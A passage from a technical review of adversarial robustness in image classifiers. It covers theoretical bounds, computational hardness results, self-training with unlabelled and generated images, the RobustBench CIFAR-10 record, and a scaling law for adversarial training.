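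Yin and colleagues study linear classifiers whose weight vector has an ℓp norm of at most W. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear case at the start. This reduction is the same for every example, so random labels multiply it by their average, which has a typical size of 1/√n. The complexity under attack is therefore at most

standard complexity + εW·d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

because W·d^(1 − 1/p) is the largest ℓ1 norm that the limit on the ℓp norm allows. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor. Khim and Loh (2018) independently found a similar upper bound.

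Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the result to attacks measured in any ℓr norm and halve the additional term. The dimension then enters through the factor

max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p))

which equals 1 whenever 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. The table gives its value for d = 3,072.

| Limit on the weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
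|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 55 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 3,072 | 55 |

A standard ℓ2 penalty on the weights is thus enough against ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks only an ℓ1 limit removes the bound's dependence on dimension. The rows aren't quite comparable, though, because they assume the same W. A weight vector spread equally over all pixels has an ℓ1 norm √d times its ℓ2 norm, so if a task needs such a vector, W has to be √d times larger under an ℓ1 limit, and the bound depends on dimension again. An ℓ1 limit helps when a few strong features are enough.

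The dimension in the attack term can also make the gap look larger than it is. Under an ℓ2 limit, the standard complexity is proportional to the length of the inputs. An image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of 0.5√d, so the standard bound also grows with the dimension. At the perturbation size of 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, the attack term adds less than a tenth to the standard bound.

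Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the robust generalization gap grew with the input dimension and that an ℓ1 penalty reduced it. The evidence for deep networks is less encouraging, since an ℓ1 penalty gave lower robust accuracy than early stopping alone in Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

Neural networks are harder to analyse because the worst perturbation has no simple formula. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack contains a term of order ε√(d/n), while known bounds for standard training depend only logarithmically on the dimension. Yin and colleagues, like Khim and Loh, derive upper bounds by replacing the adversarial loss with a surrogate that is never smaller but easier to analyse. Awasthi and colleagues object that such bounds may not carry over to the original loss. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity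 of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise notes that surrogate bounds can't limit the robust generalization gap. They limit robust test error only in terms of the surrogate training loss, which may be far above the adversarial training loss.

Awasthi and colleagues directly bound the adversarial complexity of networks with one hidden layer. Their bound includes a factor of about √(d(N + 1)·log 36), where d is the input dimension and N is the number of hidden units. For CIFAR-10 and 1,000 hidden units, that factor is about 3,300. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be uninformative with fewer than 11 million training images. They call the dependence on N problematic and propose a route to bounds without it.

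### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

None of these bounds limits the computing time a learner may use. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, there is enough data but the computation is infeasible, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm. They offer evidence against the data explanation and for the computational one.

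Their argument about data is simple. Suppose the true distribution is one of M candidates, and each candidate has a classifier with a robust error of at most β. The learner can test all M classifiers on the sample and keep the best. To reach a robust error of β + γ, it needs a number of samples of order

((β + γ)/γ²)·log M

The Gaussian lower bound essentially involves 2^d candidates, one for each choice of signs in θ, so about d samples are enough for this general method, though averaging needs only about √d. The argument also extends to continuous families, such as distributions that neural networks produce from random noise. For these, the number of samples needed is at most about the number of weights times the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner accepts slightly less robustness.

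The number of samples is then polynomial, but it can still be very large. For an image generator with 10 million weights and ten layers, the bound exceeds 100 million images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. So the theorem rules out an exponential need for data under its assumptions, but data could still be too scarce in practice. When there are 2^d candidates, testing every one also takes exponential time.

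To show that this cost can be unavoidable, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with a hidden structure. In a simplified version, class A inputs take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability along one secret direction. Class B inputs take the values −√3, 0 and √3 along that direction, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In all other directions, both classes are standard normal noise. Someone who knows the secret direction can tell the classes apart robustly, because their values along it are always at least 0.73 apart.

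Without that knowledge, the direction is hard to find. Both classes have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment of 0, like normal noise, so averages of x, x² and x³ don't help find it. The learner has to use fourth powers, and in 3,072 dimensions there are about 4 trillion different products of four coordinates. The actual construction matches many more moments, uses many secret directions and blurs the values slightly.

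Bubeck and colleagues prove that the task is hard for algorithms in the statistical query model. Such an algorithm cannot access individual examples. It can only query the average over each class of any function it chooses, and each answer has a small error. Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Any algorithm of this kind needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are far more precise than a polynomial number of samples could provide.

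The last step makes the task easy without an adversary. Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier immediately learns to use it, but an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase it. The robust classifier for this task only needs to check a limited number of directions, and about d samples are enough to identify it, so computation is the only obstacle. Nakkiran's hard-function example has a similar shortcut, but its robust classifier is very large.

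Some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, don't fit the statistical query model. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for these too, but couldn't prove it. A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task has a robust classifier that can withstand perturbations about as large as the inputs.

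Both tasks are artificial. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider a similar result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and they note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is. Their evidence shows that computation can be the obstacle, but it doesn't establish this for photographs.

Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every model. Finding a robust model is a separate problem.

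### Telling the explanations apart

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn don't list limited capacity among their four possibilities because their learner may return any classifier. In their scheme, using a network that is too small counts as a poor choice of algorithm. For someone who trains networks of a fixed size, limited capacity is a separate explanation for poor robustness, and the remedy is a larger network.

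| Main obstacle | Robust accuracy on training images | Effect of more images | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Usually low | Small | Large |
| Data | High | Large | Small |
| Computation | High or low | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Capacity is the easiest factor to test, because experimenters can widen the network, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' theorems show that a network can lack capacity despite high training accuracy, but a larger network would then raise robust test accuracy even after more training images no longer did.

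It is harder to tell whether a learner lacks data or computation. In the task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, a large network could memorise its attacked training examples and still fail on new ones, as networks do on CIFAR-10. Improvement with more examples doesn't settle the question either. In the simplified version of the task, about d examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time to identify the secret direction, but a learner that works from averages of fourth powers needs many more to estimate those averages accurately. More data would help the second learner even though the original sample was already enough to identify the direction.

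A better test would keep the images fixed and change the algorithm. If a new training method found a much more robust network of the same size from the same 50,000 images, the data and capacity were enough for at least that much robustness. Early stopping did this on a small scale in Rice and colleagues' experiments, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. But if the successful method needs little computation, that is evidence for the fourth possibility, that researchers had not yet found the right algorithm, and against the idea that reaching that level of robustness is computationally infeasible.

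Failure to find such a method proves little, because nobody knows how robust a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs could be. Experimenters could avoid this problem by generating artificial images, keeping only those on which a chosen network provably withstands the attack, and using that network's outputs as labels. A robust classifier of known size would then be certain to exist, and experimenters could generate as many images as they needed. If new networks of the same size still failed to become robust as the training set grew, the cause would probably not be a lack of capacity or of images.

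## Unlabelled and generated data as a substitute for labels

If robust accuracy is low because there are too few training images, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Photographs are easy to collect, but labelling them takes people's time. In 2019 several groups independently asked whether the additional images need labels. Carmon and colleagues studied the question in the Gaussian model and on photographs. So did Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*.

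### The part of robust error that doesn't depend on labels

Since a robust answer has to be both correct and stable under attack,

robust error ≤ standard error + Pr[ some allowed perturbation changes the answer ]

The second term doesn't contain the correct label, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled images. It is also the larger term in practice. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean test images and 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so changed answers accounted for 41.5 of the 54.2 percentage points. The learner still needs some labels, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer makes the second term zero.

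### Self-training in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, averaging n labelled inputs gives an accurate classifier long before it gives a robust one. Self-training uses the accurate classifier to label further inputs. Carmon and colleagues first compute the same average as before, w₁, from the n labelled inputs. They then guess a label ŷ = sign⟨w₁, x⟩ for each of m unlabelled inputs. Finally they average the unlabelled inputs with the guessed labels and discard w₁:

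w₂ = (1/m)(ŷ₁x₁ + … + ŷₘxₘ)

Suppose that a share e of the guesses is wrong. A correctly labelled input contributes θ plus noise to the average, and a wrongly labelled one contributes −θ plus noise. In high dimensions the result is approximately

w₂ ≈ (1 − 2e)θ + (σ/√m)·g

where g is again a vector of standard normal numbers. Multiplying a weight vector by a positive number doesn't change its answers, so wrong guesses have the same effect as more noise. To make up for them, self-training needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many inputs as averaging with correct labels.

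| Share of wrong guesses | Increase in the number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 16% | 2.1 |
| 33% | 9 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

In the example with 100 million dimensions and σ = 50, a classifier trained on one labelled input is wrong 0.003% of the time. Its guesses can therefore serve as labels for about 117 unlabelled inputs, and training on those gives a robust error of 1% at ε = 1/4, the same as training on 117 labelled inputs.

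Self-training can work even when the first classifier is inaccurate. With σ = 316, a classifier trained on 100 labelled inputs misclassifies 16% of clean inputs. Averaging needs about 8,100 labelled inputs to reach 1% robust error. Self-training reaches the same error with the 100 labelled inputs and about 17,300 unlabelled ones. It uses roughly twice as many inputs in total, but about 80 times fewer labels.

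The general theorem of Carmon and colleagues requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as their bound requires labelled ones. Most of that factor comes from a cautious step in the proof, which allows 1 − 2e to be as low as 1/6. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result with a single labelled input and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs. Neither theorem contradicts the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, because that bound applies to the total number of inputs, labelled or not, and the learner still needs that many.

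Zhai and colleagues use the unlabelled inputs first. The two classes are centred at θ and −θ, so with enough inputs the direction in which the data vary most is close to the line through both centres. They then use one labelled input to tell which end is positive. Their proof uses on the order of d unlabelled inputs, or about 100 million in the example, which is far more than self-training needs, but it does not show that the method would fail with fewer.

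Self-training fails if the first classifier is close to guessing, as the last rows of the table show. It also works less well when many of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues model irrelevant inputs as noise centred at zero. If only a share α of the inputs is relevant, the signal in w₂ is multiplied by α, and the learner needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total. That is four times as many if half are relevant and 100 times as many if a tenth are. Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training can't do better than this, up to a constant factor. Their model doesn't cover irrelevant inputs that resemble one of the classes, which are common in large collections of photographs.

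### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues train one neural network normally on the labelled images and use it to label the unlabelled ones. They then train a second network adversarially on both sets. The first network only has to be accurate on clean images, so it needs no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it classified 96.0% of test images correctly.

Their unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures gathered through keyword searches on search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the collection shows something other than the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10". After removing every image nearly identical to a CIFAR-10 test image, they kept, for each of the ten classes, the 50,000 images that the classifier rated most likely to belong to it. Many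 of the resulting 500,000 images are mislabelled, including many labelled "frog" or "deer" that show neither animal.

The second network was a WideResNet-28-10, trained with the TRADES loss. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images. Carmon and colleagues tested it at ε = 8/255 using a PGD attack with 40 steps and five random restarts, which they tuned against their own network.

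| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published TRADES model, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Their own TRADES run with early stopping, CIFAR-10 only | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Robust self-training with 500,000 more images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard self-training with the same images | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by about eight points over a run in the same paper that used the same architecture without them. With standard training, they raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, although a network at 96.0% clean accuracy also has little left to gain.

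Carmon and colleagues also measured a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy using randomized smoothing, in which a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that no small perturbation changes the result. At the smaller budget of 2/255, guaranteed accuracy was 63.8% with the unlabelled images and 58.6% without them, a gain that doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

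The effect of the number of images is less certain. Training with 100,000 of the extra images gave about half the gain of training with 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. With 40,000, the network did worse than the baseline. Carmon and colleagues suspect their training settings were unsuitable for so few images, and they warn against extrapolating the trend.

### How much the missing labels cost

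All three groups measured how much the labels contribute by running a version of the same test, which hides the labels of part of a dataset and compares the result with training on all of them. The last column of the next table gives the gain from the unlabelled images as a share of the gain from the same images with labels.

| Experiment | Labelled images | Extra images | Labelled only | Extra without labels | Extra with labels | Share of gain |
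|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 10,000 | 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, Uesato and colleagues | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.01 and 4/255 in the two SVHN experiments, so only the last column can be compared between rows. Uesato and colleagues report that their method captures over 97% of the improvement from labels, but that figure is the ratio of the two final accuracies (54.1/55.5). The share of the improvement is a little lower.

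Zhai and colleagues gained much less, possibly in part because of how they assigned labels. At each training step, they labelled each image with the current network's prediction on the clean version. That network was undergoing adversarial training and had a clean accuracy of only about 73%, so many of the labels were wrong. A separate network trained only for clean accuracy makes fewer mistakes, and its labels stay fixed. Carmon and colleagues also tried a method without fixed labels on their 500,000 images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 56.5% instead of 62.5%.

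When Zhai and colleagues trained with a single-step attack instead of the 7-step attack, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell to 2.3%.

Uesato and colleagues also tested how accurate the guessed labels have to be. They trained the first network on between 500 and 20,000 images and used it to label 16,000 others. It got 48% of the labels wrong when trained on 500 images and 7% wrong when trained on 20,000. The final network's robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the labels were wrong, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points above the best method that used no unlabelled images. Standard accuracy was much more sensitive, and fell by nearly 0.8 points for each additional point of label error.

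They attribute this to the split between the two kinds of error. A wrongly labelled image teaches the network little about what the picture shows, but still teaches it to give the same answer throughout the box around the image. The Gaussian model tolerates fewer wrong labels because it has only two classes, so labels that are 48% wrong are almost as bad as coin flips. With ten classes, random guessing would give 90% wrong labels.

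### Images from a different distribution

In the tests with hidden labels, the unlabelled images came from the same dataset as the labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels, but took the 32,000 unlabelled images from a slightly different source, 80 Million Tiny Images. Robust accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 54.1% with unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and about 32% without any unlabelled images. The Tiny Images data therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images.

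They then combined all of CIFAR-10 with larger sets from the same collection. They ranked candidate images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them, so the larger sets contain more images that were classified less confidently. They tested the networks with a 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn.

| Layers | Extra images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
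|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (TRADES) | none | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 34 | 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 34 | 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 34 | 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 70 | 200,000 | 86.8% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 106 | 200,000 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

With 34 layers, 200,000 more images raised robust accuracy by five points under the 20-step attack but by less than one under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. The larger gain under MultiTargeted also required a deeper network. Uesato and colleagues noticed that their networks had low robust accuracy even on the enlarged training sets, which suggests that the extra data had made network size, rather than the number of images, the limit.

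They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to the larger share of irrelevant pictures. The drop could also come from limited network capacity, since a network that already has difficulty fitting 200,000 images would also have difficulty with 500,000, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Carmon and colleagues gained seven points from 500,000 images of the same collection, using a classifier trained to reject irrelevant ones. They also mixed in CIFAR-10 images at a fixed rate of one half.

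Carmon and colleagues separately tested how much the images' relevance matters by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random pictures from the collection. Adversarial training of a smaller network still improved robustness noticeably when only half of the images were relevant, and at 80% it did about as well as with the original set. When all the images were random, the gain was negligible, but robustness did not fall. Training for randomized smoothing was more sensitive, and robustness fell below the baseline when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

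### Images from a generator

Suitable photographs, even unlabelled ones, are not always available. In 2021 Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues therefore trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and added the models' output to adversarial training. Their generators included a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. The generated images get their labels from a standard classifier, as in self-training, or from the class the generator was set to produce.

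Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the earlier diffusion model with a newer one that produces better images in about 20 steps. They trained on up to 50 million generated images and used no images from outside the original dataset. At ε = 8/255, their best networks reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, up from previous bests of 66.11% and 34.64%. They also beat earlier methods that used additional real photographs.

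*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that all the top models on RobustBench now use generated images. It also notes that these images still differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their usefulness for training. The experiments with Tiny Images showed a similar loss of usefulness for real photographs from a slightly different source.

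### Why generated images help

A generator trained on 50,000 labelled images can't provide any information about photographs that is not in those images or in its own design. Training the generator and then the classifier amounts to running one learning algorithm on the original dataset, so every lower bound on the number of samples still applies.

The Gaussian model shows when such an algorithm could still help. Suppose the generator estimates θ by averaging n real inputs, then produces new inputs centred at its estimate. A classifier that averages the new inputs recovers the generator's estimate, errors included, so it is no more robust than one that averages the real inputs. Now suppose the generator is built on the correct assumption that the coordinates of θ come in groups of four equal values. In the example with 100 million dimensions and σ = 50, the generator then needs about 30 real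 inputs instead of 117. A classifier without that assumption can match the generator's estimate by averaging enough generated inputs.

Generated images can pass on useful assumptions from the generator to the classifier. Diffusion models may have such assumptions about what photographs look like. Wang and colleagues attribute their gain to a better generator, which fits this explanation.

More direct evidence comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), which uses a diffusion model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing an image, as an additional training signal for the classifier. These representations are partly robust to attack. Adding them improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their effect on the classifier's features complemented that of the generated images. This suggests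 that a diffusion model learns something useful for robustness that its images alone don't provide, and that only generating more images may not be the best way to use the model.

Another explanation is that adversarial training makes models memorise their training set, and new images counteract this. Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training on CIFAR-10 alone, but not with 500,000 additional images, each used only about ten times. Their run processed about 10 million images in total, so a run of that length could draw on 50 million generated images without repeating any, which would make memorisation nearly impossible.

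More images don't always prevent robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' experiment with extra images and machine-made labels, robust accuracy still fell by about seven points by the end of training. Avoiding overfitting also can't explain the whole gain from extra images, because early stopping on the original images gives at most about 58% robust accuracy under PGD.

Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images drawn at random from a normal distribution can improve robustness. Such images contain almost no information about what a cat looks like, so they can help only by making the network's predictions more stable or its training set harder to memorise. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding that images with wrong labels are still useful. But if generated images helped only in these ways, better generators should bring little further gain.

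Wang and colleagues started from the same 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images as Schmidt and colleagues, so these images contain enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 70%. This is evidence against Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that the dataset is too small. Part of the improvement may come from capacity, because Wang and colleagues' networks were larger than those of 2018. Schmidt and colleagues' subset experiments measured how many images adversarial training needs, which turned out to be more than the best known algorithm needs.

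## How far scaling has raised robustness in image classifiers

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The best figure on the public leaderboard at the same ε is now 73.71%. Over that period, the networks grew about eightfold and the training sets several thousandfold. Training methods and attacks also changed, so the gain of nearly 28 points doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

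### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks published defences by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, usually AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, less than two points below its accuracy under the earlier attack. The next large gains came from the TRADES loss and from Carmon and colleagues' use of unlabelled photographs. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) combined additional photographs with a much larger network. In 2023 Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated images, and *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) slightly improved on their result by redesigning the network.

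The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and its width multiplier.

| Year | Work | Network | Parameters (millions) | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 37 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
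| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WideResNet-70-16 | about 267 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The history of progress would look different if robustness had been measured with AutoAttack alone. One 2021 defence, which adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network, scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the attacker also tries images made to fool the original network. A 2024 modification of the record network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that approximates the gradient of the added component. In both cases the added parts made AutoAttack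 harder to run, and most or all of the apparent gain disappeared under a better attack.

The CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this budget, all published between 2018 and 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first in June. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranked Wang and colleagues' 2023 network first in April 2026, with 42.66% robust accuracy.

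### Size, images and training method

Some leaderboard entries isolate one of the three influences. A 2022 network with the same architecture and the same 50,000 training images as Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 58.04%. The training method alone raised robust accuracy by 14 points, about half of the total gain since 2017.

With only those 50,000 images, larger networks have hardly helped. The best such entry, a WideResNet-34-20 with four times as many parameters as Mądry and colleagues' network, reached 58.09%. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, with nearly six times as many, reached 57.14% on the same images. The networks come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but none shows a clear benefit from size beyond about 46 million parameters.

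Larger networks do become more robust once there are more training images. The next table compares networks that the same group trained on data from the same source. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | – | – | 57.1% |
| With additional photographs (2020) | – | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| With 1 million generated images (2021) | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
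| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| With a better generator (2023) | – | 67.3% | 70.7% |

WideResNet-70-16 has seven times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10 and scores about three points higher in every row. Scores in the last column rise by 13.6 points from top to bottom, although the network stays the same size. The 2023 comparison slightly overstates the effect of size, because the larger network was trained on 50 million generated images and the smaller one on 20 million.

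The three influences also depend on one another. The additional photographs added nearly nine points to Gowal and colleagues' large network, far more than Uesato and colleagues had gained with a 34-layer network under a strong attack.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Published networks are hard to compare because each group changes several things at once. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied size and data systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. Each network saw nearly every image only once, so a larger set meant more new images.

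They also varied image quality by using seven generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image network's representations of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. The generators' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, with the highest from a diffusion model that they stopped after five steps.

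Training used 10-step PGD with the TRADES loss. For each image, the ten attack steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes through the network. One more forward pass supplies the clean output that the attack needs. Computing the loss on the clean and attacked images takes two passes, and the final gradient takes the equivalent of four. The total is 27, while ordinary training takes about three. For these networks the number of operations in a training run is

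operations ≈ 7,822·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (The factor is so large partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. For language models the usual factor is 6.)

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The term A/N^α shrinks as the network grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. For images of perfect quality (FID = 0), the fit gives A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Lower quality multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16, which raises the minimum loss, and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28, which reduces how much additional images can lower the loss.

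Because the exponents are small, halving the model's part of the loss takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data's part takes about 20 times as many images. Halving both therefore takes over 300 times as much computation.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation. If N·D is constant, doubling the network means halving the number of images. The loss is lowest when

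α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Since α and β are almost equal, the best division makes the model's and the data's parts of the loss about the same size. The next table applies the published constants to the best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, and converts loss to accuracy with Bartoldson and colleagues' linear fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

| Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Floor | Predicted accuracy | Measured under AutoAttack |
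|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| 79 | 340 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| 366 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% | 73.7% |

(Here a repeated image counts each time the network sees it.)

Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images. It beat the larger network by about a percentage point, more than the fit predicted. Their record network, the WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million images drawn from a pool of 300 million, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

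The last two columns agree slightly better than they should, because the formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The fit therefore underestimates these networks by roughly a point, which may be because the mixture included real images and the fitted runs had none. In a more demanding check, the formula closely predicted the loss on images from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

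A network trained only on generated images, each used once, reached 71.7%, more than Wang and colleagues' network. Real images still influenced the result indirectly, through the generators.

When the generated training images are poor, more of any increase in computation should go to the network, because adding images soon stops helping. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the best split from the lowest loss that any of their runs reached at each amount of computation. With the worst generator, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of computation and the best number of images as the 0.27 power. With a better generator, at an FID of 1.76, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43. For perfect images the fitted formula gives 0.48 and 0.52, so network and data should grow at almost the same rate, as researchers had found for language models without adversarial training.

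Training a network half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more computation, and the smaller network then takes less computation to run.

Debenedetti and colleagues had fitted scaling laws to the same benchmark in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), and found that more computation improves adversarial training less than it does standard training. Their study was smaller and did not include image quality, so it can't show that a better generator lowers the floor.

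### The predicted limit

The fitted formula gives a robust accuracy of about 84% with the best image generator, a network of unlimited size and unlimited images, and about 90% with perfect images. Ten times the computation of the record run would add only about 2.4 points if the generator stayed the same.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect training images. That is about 700 million times as many as their record run used, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Under their formula, the best use of that budget is to train a network of nearly 3 trillion parameters on some 45 trillion images, and its predicted accuracy is still slightly less than 89%. They conclude that progress requires better training algorithms and architectures instead of more computation.

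The limit is less certain than the formula implies. The runs give no direct evidence about robustness at 10³⁰ operations, nine orders of magnitude beyond the record run, and E is a constant chosen to fit the curve over the range tested. A second formula, which allows for overfitting to low-quality images, gives E = 0.52 instead of 0.48, and a limit of about 87%.

The simplest method Bartoldson and colleagues use fits a power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss at each amount of computation. For the generator with an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The main formula predicts 0.61 and has a floor of 0.56 for the same generator, so it cannot reach 0.50 at any budget. On the accuracy line, the two predictions correspond to about 88% and 80%. They describe the results of their methods as similar, which is true for budgets near those they tested. The floor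 is partly an assumption of the main formula.

The estimate of the computation needed also assumes today's training method. With the same 50,000 images and the same architecture, better training methods raised robust accuracy from 44% in 2017 to 58% in 2022. The scaling law can't predict such gains because it describes how a single method scales.

### Images that no longer match their labels

A limit below 100% could mean that the fit is wrong or that some attacks change the image enough to make its original label incorrect. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack.

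Three members of the research team labelled each attacked image with one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images and was right on 44%.

If people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the limit from the scaling law.

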